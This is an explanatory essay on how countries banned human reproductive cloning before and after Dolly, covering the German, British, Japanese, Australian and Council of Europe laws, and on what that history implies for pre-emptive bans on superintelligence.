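# National bans on human reproductive cloning as a precedent for banning superintelligence before it is built

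## Human cloning and what it means to ban something not yet built

Human reproductive cloning means creating an embryo that is genetically near-identical to an existing or dead person and bringing it to birth. Nobody had done this in February 1997, when news broke that scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland had cloned an adult sheep, Dolly. Many legislatures outlawed it anyway. *Variations and voids* (2004), a survey of cloning law in thirty countries, counts twenty-three with national legislation, some of it older than Dolly, and none that permitted reproductive cloning. In 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning.

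People who want governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks, cite this history as a precedent because legislatures outlawed human cloning before anyone had cloned a human. Assessing that precedent requires some biology, because the cloning laws worked by forbidding particular steps in a laboratory procedure.

### Two ways to make a genetic copy

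Nearly every cell in an animal's body carries the same genes in its nucleus, but a specialised cell, such as a skin or udder cell, uses only some of them. For more than forty years before Dolly, biologists had been testing whether such a cell could still direct the growth of a whole animal. The US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, in *The Science and Application of Cloning* (1997), describes how John Gurdon and colleagues moved nuclei from the skin cells of adult frogs into eggs without nuclei in 1975. About 4% grew into tadpoles, but none became an adult frog. Many biologists concluded that an adult mammal's cell could not be used to grow a whole animal.

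Dolly the sheep was cloned from an adult cell by nuclear transfer, in which the nucleus of a body cell goes into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* (Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues, 1997) describes the steps. The team grew cells from the udder of a six-year-old Finn Dorset ewe, then cut the nutrient serum in the culture from 10% to 0.5% for five days, which pushed the cells into a resting state. They collected unfertilised eggs from Scottish Blackface ewes and took out the chromosomes. Electric pulses fused each emptied egg with an udder cell and started the egg developing, as a sperm normally would. The new embryos spent six days in the tied-off oviducts of sheep. The team then moved those that had developed far enough into other ewes to be carried to term.

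The name of the technique is slightly misleading. Pattinson and Kind, in *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning* (2017), point out that judges and school textbooks describe extracting a nucleus and inserting it into the egg, but the Roslin team fused the egg with the entire donor cell. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce its energy, carry a few genes of their own, and a clone made by fusion gets mitochondria from both the egg and the donor cell. The clone is therefore not quite genetically identical to the donor, unless the egg comes from the donor or the donor's mother.

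The other route, embryo splitting, is much older and simpler. A technician fertilises an egg with sperm, waits until the embryo has two or four cells, and separates them so that each can develop alone. Identical twins arise naturally in much the same way. The method can make only a few copies, because the cells soon lose the capacity to develop into a whole embryo. The National Research Council, in *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002), put the limit at probably four identical humans. Splitting also copies only an embryo, which has two genetic parents, and never a living adult. Nuclear transfer can copy an adult, in numbers limited only by the supply of eggs and wombs. The public alarm in 1997 was about the prospect of a "delayed" twin of an existing person.

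### What the Dolly experiment implied for humans

The usual summary of the experiment, one success in 277 attempts, is correct but doesn't show when the failures occurred. Wilmut and colleagues used three kinds of donor cell, and their counts for each are below.

| Stage | Adult udder cells | Fetal cells | Embryo-derived cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs fused with a donor cell | 277 | 172 | 385 |
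| Embryos that developed far enough to transfer | 29 | 47 | 126 |
| Embryos transferred | 29 | 40 | 87 |
| Ewes that received them | 13 | 16 | 32 |
| Pregnancies | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| Live lambs | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Of the 277 reconstructed embryos made from udder cells, 248 were never transferred to surrogate ewes. The other 29 went into 13 ewes, one of which became pregnant and gave birth to Dolly. The famous ratio of one lamb to 277 embryos therefore mostly reflects embryos that failed within six days, before transfer. The later losses occurred with the other two cell types. Across all three types, the ewes lost 62% of the fetuses detected by ultrasound, against an estimated 6% after natural mating, and one of the eight lambs died within minutes of birth.

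Early failures would still have mattered a great deal in humans, because each one uses up an egg. The count of 277 covers only successful fusions, about 64% of those tried, so the number of eggs used was nearer 430. The National Research Council expected that a single human attempt would either involve scores of egg donors or expose a few women to high levels of hormones.

Four more years of animal experiments had not improved the results much. In *Animal Reproductive Cloning Data Tables on Reproductive Cloning Efficiency and Defects*, which the National Research Council compiled from experiments up to August 2001, most attempts with adult cells produced between 0.3 and 3 live births per hundred reconstructed embryos. One cattle experiment did far better, with five calves from 47 embryos, but three died soon after birth. These figures overstate the technique's success, since the tables leave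 out every experiment that produced no live animal. There was also reason to fear that humans would be harder to clone than sheep, because the human egg has less time to reset the donor nucleus. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission noted that a human embryo switches on its own genes at the four-to-eight-cell stage, while a sheep embryo does so at eight to sixteen cells.

In its chapter on *Ethical Considerations*, the commission argued that no conscientious physician should try to clone a child. Doctors may take risks with an untested treatment when a patient is ill, but with cloning nobody is at risk until the experiment begins. The law professor John Robertson had told the commission that the attempt could count as an experiment for the child's benefit, because the child would not otherwise have existed. The commission replied that this reasoning would excuse any amount of suffering,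 as long as the child would otherwise never have been conceived. That seems right, but it does not address a more modest objection, which the commission also recorded, that the law already lets couples conceive when they know their child may inherit a serious disease.

Both American bodies based their verdict on the state of the technique at the time. The commission called attempts at human cloning unacceptable "at this time". The National Research Council judged the procedure "dangerous and likely to fail" and wanted the scientific case for a ban reviewed within five years. Scientists had cloned more than twenty species of mammal by 2017, according to Pattinson and Kind, and monkeys cloned from fetal cells followed in 2018. As cloned animals get healthier, the case for a ban based only on safety becomes weaker.

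### Reproductive and research cloning

Research cloning, or therapeutic cloning, creates cloned human embryos for study or for stem cells, with no pregnancy. As in reproductive cloning, a researcher fuses a body cell with an egg whose nucleus has been removed, prompts it to divide, and waits for it to become a blastocyst, a ball of roughly 64 to 200 cells. A doctor would then place the blastocyst in a womb to produce a child. To obtain stem cells, a researcher instead removes cells from the blastocyst four or five days after the fusion, which ends its development, and grows them in a dish. In 2002, the hope was to turn such cells into tissue that a patient's immune system would accept because it would carry the patient's own nuclear genes.

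A legislature can therefore ban cloning at either of two stages. A partial ban forbids only reproductive cloning, in practice by prohibiting the transfer of a cloned embryo to a womb. A full ban also covers research cloning, so it forbids the first laboratory step.

The National Research Council favoured banning reproductive cloning but not research cloning. Its evidence concerned miscarriages, sick newborns and danger to mothers, which arise only when someone becomes pregnant. The New Atlantis (2015), an American journal of technology and society, called the distinction between the two kinds of cloning "spurious", arguing that all cloning is reproductive. Opponents of research cloning who take this view object to making the embryo at all, whatever happens to it afterwards. Safety studies in sheep or cattle could not settle this disagreement, because the two sides differ over what a human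 embryo is.

They also differed over enforcement, a disagreement that evidence could help settle. If laboratories are allowed to keep cloned blastocysts, someone might secretly implant one. The National Research Council acknowledged this risk but argued that a criminal penalty for implantation should be enough, especially since rules protecting human research subjects would cover every experiment that needed donated eggs. In the same report, however, the council observed that private fertility clinics outside federal regulation already had much of the necessary equipment and skill. How far a partial ban can be trusted depends a good deal on whether anyone monitors those clinics.

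### Pre-emptive bans and their legal forms

A pre-emptive ban legally forbids something before anyone has done or built it. In *Clinton And Cloning* (1997), the National Public Radio reporter Joe Palca called President Bill Clinton's order against federal funding of human cloning pre-emptive because no federal project was under way. The laws that followed Dolly were pre-emptive in a fairly limited sense. No human clone existed, but the method had worked in a sheep, and fertility clinics were collecting eggs and transferring embryos every day, so lawmakers knew what an attempt would look like and could name the step they wanted to forbid.

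Reproductive cloning is technically legal where no law addresses it. Governments and professions have six main ways to restrict it, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. A funding restriction withholds public money. Clinton's *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (1997), dated 4 March, directed that no federal funds go to cloning human beings. It put no duty on private laboratories, which Clinton could only urge to observe the ban voluntarily.
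2. A professional guideline binds the members of a profession. Ireland had no cloning statute in 2004, but its Medical Council treated the creation of embryos for experiments as professional misconduct and could take away a doctor's licence.
3. A declaration is a statement that states adopt together without creating a binding legal duty, as the United Nations did in 2005.
4. A moratorium is a prohibition meant to be temporary, which ends on a date or when some condition is met. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission recommended a period with no attempts, to allow time for animal research and public debate. Israel passed a five-year prohibition in 1999.
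5. A criminal statute threatens offenders with punishment. Under the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001*, which the UK Parliament passed that December, anyone who places in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation" faces up to ten years in prison.
6. A treaty binds the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) prohibits any intervention that seeks to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. The Council of Europe opened it for signature on 12 January 1998, and it came into force on 1 March 2001.

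This ranking reflects formal legal weight, which is an uncertain guide to what would stop a determined doctor. The European protocol carries no sanctions of its own and relies on each state to enforce it, and Portugal had ratified it by 2004 without passing any cloning law. An Irish doctor who could lose a licence may have had more to fear than a Portuguese one. The forms also overlap, since Israel's moratorium was a statute. Some groups had already announced that they meant to clone a human, and the National Research Council judged that an enforceable ban with substantial penalties had a much better chance of stopping them than a moratorium or a voluntary system.

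The wording of a ban can matter as much as its form. The British offence appears not to cover embryos made by splitting, because they start with fertilisation, whereas the preamble of the European protocol names both embryo splitting and nuclear transfer.

### The sense in which superintelligence is unbuilt

Superintelligence generally means AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks, though each bill that would prohibit it has its own legal definition. As of December 2026, nobody has built such a system. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, and current models outdo nearly everyone at much of mathematics and programming, but skilled people still have an edge in some areas, including open-ended scientific research.

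"Unbuilt" therefore means something different in the two cases. A cloned child has either been born or not, and a genetic test could settle a disputed claim, much as the Roslin team used DNA to confirm that their lambs came from the donor cells. AI ability rises task by task and at uneven speed. There may be no single event comparable to a birth, and two observers who agree about every test result could still disagree about whether a system is superintelligent. A legislature that wants to act before superintelligence is built would have to decide what level of ability is too late, while companies already sell systems that are partway to that level.

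## Cloning laws before Dolly and the first responses to her, 1984 to 1998

Several of the bans that people credit to Dolly predate her. Of the countries surveyed in *Variations and voids*, six already had a relevant statute when news of Dolly broke: Spain (1988), Germany and the United Kingdom (1990), Sweden (1991), Austria (1992) and Iceland (May 1996).

These statutes dealt mainly with research on human embryos. In 1978 Louise Brown became the first child born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg in the laboratory and transfer the embryo to a womb. Once embryos existed outside the body, governments had to decide what researchers could do with them, and cloning was one of many practices they considered.

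The same year, the science journalist David Rorvik caused a cloning scare with a book claiming he had helped a millionaire clone himself, according to *The Historical Development of Cloning Technology and the Role of Regulation* (Paul, 2003). Scientists dismissed the story at a congressional hearing, which Rorvik failed to attend, and Congress passed no law. At that point, the most anyone had grown from an adult cell was a tadpole.

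### The Warnock committee and the 14-day rule

In July 1982 the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to propose rules for human fertilisation and embryology, a field in which no country had yet legislated. Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, reconstructs the committee's debates from government files released in 2016. The sixteen members readily accepted IVF but split over research on embryos, and spent all of 9 November 1983 on that question. They first discussed a tally of letters from the public. Eight letters supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 objected to experiments on embryos.

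The committee's staff had listed possible cut-off points for research at five or six days, when the embryo begins to implant in the womb, at eleven or twelve days, when it finishes, and at fourteen days. They warned that a limit based on how long an embryo could survive in a dish would be somewhat arbitrary, since a technical advance could overturn it. The members therefore wanted a limit tied to a change in the embryo itself, and they chose the primitive streak, a groove that appears at about two weeks, when the embryo starts to form its layers of tissue. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is arguably not yet one individual. Franklin stresses that other facts about the embryo could have supported a different line, so biology alone did not determine the choice. Seven of the sixteen members still dissented over embryo research.

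*Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* reports that an American federal ethics board had already proposed the 14-day limit in 1979, when researchers struggled to keep embryos alive at all and two weeks seemed more than enough. Monahan (2016), in *Why this lab-grown human embryo has reignited an old ethical debate*, reports that about seven days remained an almost insurmountable barrier until 2016, when two teams grew embryos for about a week longer. Until then, the rule had for some three decades forbidden something that nobody knew how to do.

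That made the rule easy for scientists to accept, so their perfect compliance before 2016 is poor evidence that the rule restrained anyone. The years since then provide better evidence. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) reports that a few studies have kept human embryos alive for 12 or 13 days. The council found none that went past 14, even in places where the law might allow it. Restraint probably explains some of this, but technical difficulty may too, since those embryos did not develop entirely normally.

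### The British licensing law of 1990

The government published Warnock's report on 18 July 1984. The committee recommended allowing research on embryos only under licence and only up to the fourteenth day, according to Hansard (1984), the record of parliamentary debates. A new statutory body, with many members from outside medicine and science, would license and inspect both public and private centres.

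Members of Parliament at first opposed research on IVF embryos. In February 1985 they voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned it entirely, but the bill never became law. Hammond-Browning (2015), in *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, attributes their later change of mind to a united campaign by scientists at a time when the scientists' religious opponents were increasingly divided. Parliament passed a statute six years after the report.

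Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, nobody may create, keep or use an embryo without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)* describes the authority as the first body of its kind in the world. Keeping an embryo past the limit became a crime, which now carries up to ten years in prison. Franklin describes the arrangement as a bargain in which scientists could continue controversial work in exchange for very close supervision. Licensing also helped enforcement in a way a simple ban would not, because the authority knew which laboratories held embryos and could inspect them.

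The Act also contained a clause against cloning, which barred any licence from authorising "replacing a nucleus of a cell of an embryo" with a nucleus taken from another person or embryo. The clause did not cover the method that produced Dolly, because the Roslin team put a body cell into an unfertilised egg, which is not an embryo. The general licensing requirement was therefore the only barrier to human cloning in Britain, and in 2001 the High Court ruled that it did not cover embryos made by nuclear transfer.

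### Germany and the other early bans

Germany's *Embryo Protection Act* (1990) defines cloning by its result, without specifying a technique. Section 6 makes it a crime to artificially cause a human embryo to develop with "the same genetic information" as another embryo, a fetus, or a living or dead person. Placing such an embryo in a woman is also a crime. Both offences carry up to five years in prison or a fine, and attempting either is a crime too. The first offence is complete once the embryo develops, even if no one becomes pregnant, so this is a full ban. The act took effect on 1 January 1991.

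On 21 March 1997, less than a month after Wilmut and colleagues published their results on Dolly, the Bundestag asked the government whether the Act needed changing. The reply, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bericht zur Frage eines gesetzgeberischen Handlungsbedarfs beim Embryonenschutzgesetz* (1998), concluded that Section 6 covered nuclear transfer, the method used to create Dolly. Its main argument was that the clause mentions copies of living and dead people, and nuclear transfer was the only conceivable way to make such copies.

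The government still had to answer two objections. In one, a press commentator suggested that a clone would escape the ban because its mitochondrial genes differ from the donor's. The government replied that "the same" in this law did not mean a perfect match, and that 13 mitochondrial genes were too few to matter among the roughly 100,000 genes that scientists then thought a human cell contained.

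The more serious objection was that the Act defines an embryo as a *fertilised* egg, counted from the fusion of the egg's and sperm's nuclei, and cloning involves no fertilisation. The government argued that the definition was not meant to be exhaustive. But the German constitution forbids courts to stretch a criminal law beyond its wording, so the government recommended rewriting the definition to cover any human egg able to make its first division. It also found a small gap. The Act presumes that an embryo is viable for the first 24 hours after the nuclei fuse, so that prosecutors do not have to prove it. No nuclei fuse in a cloned embryo, so the presumption would not apply, and a researcher who experimented on one at this early stage might have escaped punishment.

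The British and German laws both rested on the assumption that every embryo begins with a sperm and an egg. The German ban was better suited to the technique that produced Dolly because it described what the offender makes, so it would still cover a new method. But this wording led to an argument over how similar a copy has to be.

Of the remaining early laws, *Variations and voids* classes Spain's and Iceland's as full bans and Sweden's and Austria's as implicit ones, adding that the Swedish law may have gaps. Austria's Act No. 275 of 1 July 1992, a law on reproductive medicine, rules out cloning through its general limits on how doctors may use eggs and embryos.

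Cloning was already partly possible when these legislatures acted. Animal breeders often split embryos to produce twins, and according to the German government's review, researchers in Washington split human embryos in 1993, using abnormally fertilised ones that could not have developed for long. Copying an adult remained unproven until Dolly.

### The first year after the announcement

The first year brought a mixture of laws, advice and declarations. The dates for Mexico, Peru and Denmark below come from *Variations and voids*.

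| Date | Response | Whom it bound by late February 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 1997 | President Clinton's ban on federal funding | US federal agencies |
| 7 May 1997 | Mexico's General Health Law | Everyone in Mexico |
| June 1997 | Report of the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission | Nobody |
| 9 July 1997 | Peru's General Law No. 26842 | Everyone in Peru |
| 1997 | Denmark's Law No. 460 | Everyone in Denmark |
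| October 1997 | California's five-year ban, in effect from 1 January 1998 | Everyone in California |
| 11 November 1997 | UNESCO's declaration on the human genome | Nobody |
| 12 January 1998 | Council of Europe protocol opens for signature | Nobody |

On 24 February 1997 Clinton asked the commission to report within ninety days, and he cut off federal money for human cloning before it did. In June the commission recommended going further, with a federal law against anyone, publicly or privately funded, trying to create a child by nuclear transfer. It wanted the law to include a sunset clause, so that the ban would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. An expert body would review the science and the ethical debate before then.

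The sunset clause followed from the commission's reasoning. Its members agreed that cloning was too dangerous for the child, but not on whether it would be wrong if it became safe. Since the danger depended on the state of the technique, their findings did not justify a permanent ban. The weakness of this design is that the ban ends unless legislators renew it, so a deadlock would make cloning legal again even if it were no safer.

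California was the only American state to legislate in that first year, and its law had the same design. It banned cloning a human being for five years and defined cloning as nuclear transfer to start a pregnancy, so it did not cover research cloning.

In November the members of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights. The declaration was not binding, but Article 11 says that practices "contrary to human dignity", such as reproductive cloning, "shall not be permitted". The Deutscher Bundestag report calls the declaration the first substantive text on human rights in genome research from an assembly of states from every continent, and predicts that it will set standards for years.

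Germany did not join the consensus on the declaration, although its delegation had lobbied successfully for the condemnation of cloning. The German public was still arguing over a related European treaty, and the government did not want to preempt that debate.

### The Council of Europe protocol

That treaty was the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, which the Council of Europe, then an organisation of forty states, opened for signature in Oviedo on 4 April 1997, weeks after the news of Dolly. The council's Committee of Ministers adopted a protocol against cloning on 6 November, a little over eight months after the announcement. It could move this quickly because it was adding a short text to an existing treaty. Negotiators had first thought of putting the ban into a planned protocol on embryo protection, but work on that had barely begun, and waiting for it would have caused a long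 delay.

The Council of Europe's protocol bans the creation of genetically identical human beings in a single sentence, and defines them as those sharing "the same nuclear gene set". Only the genes in the nucleus count under this definition, so the ban still covers a clone whose mitochondrial genes differ from the original's, which had been a concern in Germany.

The Council of Europe's reasons for its ban differ from the American ones. The *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention* (1998) bases the prohibition mainly on human dignity, which it holds to be at risk when people are made as instruments for someone else's purposes. It adds that everyone has an interest in the essentially random composition of their own genes, because a person is less free if a third party has fixed their genetic make-up in advance. Yet identical twins share a nuclear gene set and are no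 less free for it. The council answers that it objects to the deliberate choice, and that the protocol does not discriminate against natural twins. This meets the objection only partly, because it does not explain why a chosen set of genes would constrain a child more than the same set arrived at by chance. The council's argument does not depend on the failure rate in sheep, so the protocol has no sunset clause, and the council rejected in advance any future case in which cloning might seem not to treat the child as an instrument.

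A state that ratifies the protocol accepts it as part of the Oviedo convention, which requires parties to give effect to its rules in their own law and to provide suitable sanctions. The convention lets states restrict many of its rights for reasons such as public safety or public health, but the protocol forbids them to permit cloning for those reasons. A party may still withdraw at any time by writing to the Secretary General, and the withdrawal takes effect three to four months later.

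The sentence is ambiguous because the drafters left each state to define "human being" for itself. When the Netherlands signed, it declared that the term meant only someone who had been born, which limits the ban to reproductive cloning. The German government read the term as covering embryos from the start, which extends the ban to research cloning. The ambiguity helped states with opposing views of the embryo support the same text. Its legal effect was limited because Article 18 of the parent convention already prohibits creating embryos for research.

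Nineteen states signed on the first day, according to the Council of Europe treaty record. Signing signals only an intention to join, and the protocol needed five ratifications before it could bind anyone. Slovakia, Slovenia, Greece, Spain and Georgia ratified it between October 1998 and November 2000, so it did not take force until 2001.

The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) shows 24 ratifications by November 2025. Nine states had signed without ratifying, including France, Italy, Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands. Britain, Germany, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Russia had never signed. The United States, Canada and Japan were also entitled to sign but never had.

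This list doesn't show which states tolerated cloning, since Germany and Austria already had full bans at home, and France, Italy and Denmark had them by 2004. The obstacle was often the parent convention, because a state cannot join the protocol without also joining the convention. Germany, Belgium and Poland had abstained when the Council of Europe ministers voted to adopt it. Britain's 1990 Act conflicted with the convention because it lets researchers create embryos under licence, while Germany's rules on embryos were too strict to fit it easily. Both countries stayed outside the protocol, though neither government opposed a ban on reproductive cloning.

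### Richard Seed

In the first week of January 1998, news spread that Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist who had worked on fertility techniques, planned to open a clinic and clone people for infertile couples. He had not raised the money for the clinic, and few scientists thought he could do it, but American politicians responded within days. In his radio address of 10 January, Clinton pressed Congress to pass a five-year ban. Later that month the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, asserted that nobody could attempt human cloning without its permission. Senators introduced new bills within weeks.

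The European protocol opened for signature two days after Clinton's address, but it could not have been a response to Seed because the ministers had adopted the text in November. Seed may have made the signing more newsworthy, and he gave governments a reason to keep working on their laws. When the German government reported on its own Act that June, it mentioned that individual scientists abroad had publicly announced plans to apply the technique to humans, though its review had begun the previous spring.

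Seed's main effect was therefore on the timing of American action, and the activity he prompted produced no federal statute. When Rorvik claimed in 1978 that a human clone already existed, Congress held a hearing and took no further action. Seed had no more backing than Rorvik and claimed only that he intended to clone a human, yet within a week the president was asking for a law. Between the two claims, scientists had cloned a sheep from an adult cell, so legislators could no longer rely on biologists to explain that human cloning was impossible.

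### The count after twelve months

By late February 1998, a year after Dolly was announced, new statutes in Mexico, Peru, Denmark and California bound private researchers. Four is a minimum, since the survey behind the national figures covers only thirty countries. The other responses put no legal duty on private laboratories. Three full national bans had followed Dolly, fewer than the five passed between 1988 and 1996.

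The new laws also mostly did not apply where people were most able to attempt human cloning. The United States had a large and lightly regulated fertility industry, and no statute prohibited a privately funded doctor outside California from cloning a human. Britain, where Dolly was born, relied on an Act whose cloning clause described a different procedure from the one that produced her.

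## National cloning statutes, 1998 to 2004

Most national laws against cloning came after that first year. In *Variations and voids*, published in December 2004, the legal scholars Shaun Pattinson and Timothy Caulfield surveyed the thirty countries for which they could get reliable information. They read the statutes where possible, in the original or in English translation, and filled gaps from published accounts and from correspondents in places such as Greece and Finland. Twenty-three of the thirty countries had statutes, but that share is a poor guide to the world as a whole, because nineteen of the countries are European, none is African, and Japan is missing, although it had passed a cloning law in 2000.

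Pattinson and Caulfield were partly answering a Canadian senator who had claimed in February of that year that the "immense majority" of countries with recent laws banned both reproductive and research cloning. They found agreement only on reproductive cloning. Seventeen of the thirty countries did not permit research cloning, and up to thirteen possibly did. These totals involve some judgement. The *Variations and voids* table lists fourteen countries whose statutes prohibit research cloning, one of them (Sweden) with possible gaps, and a fifteenth, the Netherlands, with a moratorium. The figure of seventeen presumably also counts places like Ireland, which had no statute but where lawyers read the constitution as protecting embryos outside the body.

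Few of the thirteen had decided to allow research cloning, and only Belgium and the United Kingdom had passed laws to permit it. In Finland, Israel, Russia and Sweden it seemed to be legal because the drafters had left a gap. Greece's law of December 2002 also left a gap, but on purpose, since the government wrote in its explanatory memorandum that "only reproductive cloning is prohibited".

Countries with matching laws could also have different reasons for them, such as human dignity or safety. Pattinson and Caulfield add that even support for a temporary ban is ambiguous, since someone who sees nothing wrong with cloning might support one as the most effective way to get cloning accepted eventually. The laws are good evidence that politicians agreed in 2004 on what to forbid, but weaker evidence that the agreement would have survived if cloning had become safe.

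### The British ban and the Quintavalle case

Britain's 1990 Act did not name nuclear transfer, the method that produced Dolly, so it could restrict human cloning only through its general requirement for a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. After Dolly, government lawyers advised that a court would probably find that embryos made this way needed a licence. If so, the authority could prevent reproductive cloning by refusing to license it. In August 2000 ministers announced that they would write the ban into statute, but they did not introduce a bill. Instead, early in 2001, they widened the purposes for which researchers could use embryos to include the study and treatment of serious diseases, intending this to cover research on cloned embryos.

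Bruno Quintavalle, a campaigner for the anti-abortion ProLife Alliance, challenged the government's reading of the Act. The Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", and nuclear transfer involves no fertilisation. On 15 November 2001, in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*, Mr Justice Crane agreed that an embryo made this way fell outside the Act. He accepted that the government had a "powerful case" for reading the law according to its purpose but kept to its literal words.

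The ruling's immediate effect was the opposite of what an anti-abortion group would have wanted. Klotzko observed in *A cloning emergency in Britain* that it removed both the means of prohibiting reproductive cloning and the basis for licensing research cloning. Anyone in Britain could now make a cloned embryo and place it in a womb without the authority's permission.

Ministers had a bill before the House of Lords eleven days later. In *HL Deb 26 November 2001 vol 629 cc10-60* (2001), the health minister Lord Hunt justified the hurry by citing an announcement from the United States the previous day about the cloning of human embryos. Hazel Blears, also a health minister, told the Commons that people overseas had said they intended to come to Britain to clone a child. Others doubted the urgency. Baroness Knight asked whether Parliament was really rushing to stop one Italian scientist, and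 the MP Lynne Jones wrote in her summary of the week, *Topical Issue, week ending 30 November 2001* (2001), that there was "no imminent threat" of cloned embryos or babies.

The Lords passed the bill in a day. Hansard's *Human Reproductive Cloning Bill* shows that the Commons opened its main debate at 3.32 pm, defeated a hostile amendment by 288 votes to 49 at 7 pm, and then passed the bill without discussing any change to its text. The bill became law on 4 December, nineteen days after the ruling.

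The UK Parliament defined the offence in one sentence, which applies to anyone who "places in a woman a human embryo" that "has been created otherwise than by fertilisation". The Act does not forbid making such embryos, because the government wanted scientists to be able to make them for research. Both houses had voted by large majorities earlier that year to allow more embryo research, and ministers hoped that cells from cloned embryos would help to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. The woman is liable only if she knowingly and actively takes part.

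Critics in both houses pointed out that the sentence did not stop anyone from placing a cloned embryo in an animal or an artificial womb, or from making cloned embryos in Britain and exporting them to a clinic abroad. Hunt acknowledged that the bill was not comprehensive and promised further legislation if the government lost its appeal. According to Lynne Jones, ministers rejected the alternative of widening the definition of an embryo in the 1990 Act to include those made by nuclear transfer or any similar manipulation. That would have put all work on cloned embryos under the licensing authority immediately, but ministers preferred to see first whether a court ruling would achieve this.

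The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on 18 January 2002, and the House of Lords upheld the reversal on 13 March 2003. In *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, the law lords held that the words "where fertilisation is complete" settled when the Act begins to protect an embryo, not which embryos it protects. Parliament had passed the Act to protect live human embryos outside the body, and how scientists created them did not matter.

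A critic argued in the Progress Educational Trust's *Shoddy judgement from law lords* that the judges had misread Parliament's purpose. In the critic's view, Parliament plainly disliked cloning because in 1990 it had outlawed the one technique it named, so judges who followed its purpose should have found that the Act banned all cloning. The difficulty is that Parliament wanted both to bring embryos under control and to stop cloning, and for research cloning these aims led to different results. A German court, bound by the wording of a criminal law, might not have stretched the text.

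British law left reproductive cloning unregulated for nineteen days and research cloning for about two months. After that, making a cloned embryo required a licence, and placing one in a woman was illegal even with a licence. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority granted its first licence for research cloning in August 2004.

### What other countries prohibited

Other governments set different limits on cloning. The table compares Britain's law with those of six other countries, based on the statutes where possible and otherwise on *Variations and voids* and The New Atlantis' *Overview of International Human Embryonic Stem Cell Laws*.

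| Country | Instrument | What it prohibits | Research cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Act of December 2000 | Transferring a cloned embryo to a human or animal womb | Left to ministerial guidelines, which at first ruled it out |
| United Kingdom | Act of December 2001 | Placing in a woman an embryo not created by fertilisation | Allowed under licence |
| Australia | Act of December 2002 | Creating, placing, importing or exporting a cloned embryo | Prohibited |
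| China | Ministerial rules of 2003 | Reproductive cloning | Allowed for up to 14 days of growth |
| Canada | Act of 2004 | Creating or implanting a "human clone" | Prohibited |
| France | Law of July 2004 | Reproductive cloning, and creating embryos by nuclear transfer for research, commerce or therapy | Prohibited |
| South Korea | Act in force from January 2005 | Reproductive cloning | Not expressly prohibited, according to the 2004 survey |

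Japan's law, like the British one, applies its heaviest penalty to transferring an embryo to a womb. The *Act on Regulation of Human Cloning Techniques* (2000, Japanese Law Translation) sets a maximum of ten years in prison, a fine of ten million yen, or both. The rules for making a cloned embryo are lighter. A researcher must notify the science minister and then wait up to sixty days, during which the minister can order changes or stop the project. Failing to notify the minister carries at most a year in prison.

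The minister sets guidelines on which embryos researchers may make. Under the version in *Guidelines for handling embryos* (2006), they could make only one of the nine regulated kinds, an animal embryo containing human cells, so research cloning was prohibited. But the minister could lift this restriction after consulting other officials, without a vote in parliament. The opposition Democratic Party had proposed a firmer rival bill, described in *Human dignity and human embryo* (2006), that called the human embryo a "sprout of human life" and would have restricted the making of any human embryo.

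Australia's *Prohibition of Human Cloning Act 2002* set the same maximum sentence, fifteen years in prison, for creating a cloned embryo and for placing one in a patient. A scientist who cloned an embryo could face that sentence even if they discarded the embryo the next day. Defendants could not argue that the embryo would have died anyway, which was a sensible precaution because many cloned sheep embryos had failed.

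Prison sentences varied more widely than what the bans prohibited. The maximum for reproductive cloning was five years in Germany, ten in Britain and Japan, and fifteen in Australia. According to The New Atlantis, the sentence was up to twelve years in Slovakia and between ten and twenty in Italy.

China's rules were the weakest of the seven. The science and health ministries issued them as ethical principles for stem cell research, requiring informed consent, an ethics committee at each institution, and that experiments end at fourteen days. The New Atlantis describes them as vague and lacking strong means of enforcement. The science ministry's funding committees checked compliance, so the minority of projects funded elsewhere fell outside the rules.

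The opening article of South Korea's *Bioethics and Biosafety Act* (2004) lists creating conditions in which the life sciences can develop as one of the law's aims, alongside protecting human dignity. When Pattinson and Caulfield wrote, the government was preparing to approve a limited amount of research cloning.

Many of these legislatures expected to reconsider their laws. Australia's Act required an independent review covering medical advances and "community standards", with a report to parliament within three years. Canada's law required a parliamentary review within three years of coming into effect. The Dutch law included a way to lift its ban on creating embryos for research. The bans in these three countries stayed in force unless legislators changed them. Israel, New Zealand and Russia instead passed time-limited laws, and the Center for Public Integrity's *A human rights issue*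 (2004) reports that Russia's moratorium was to last until 2007.

### Banning a technique or banning a result

The British problem began in 1990, when Parliament named only one technique in its law. Parliament had meant to outlaw human cloning, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Never mind the law on cloning*, but a law that defines an offence by its method can cover only the methods its drafters know about.

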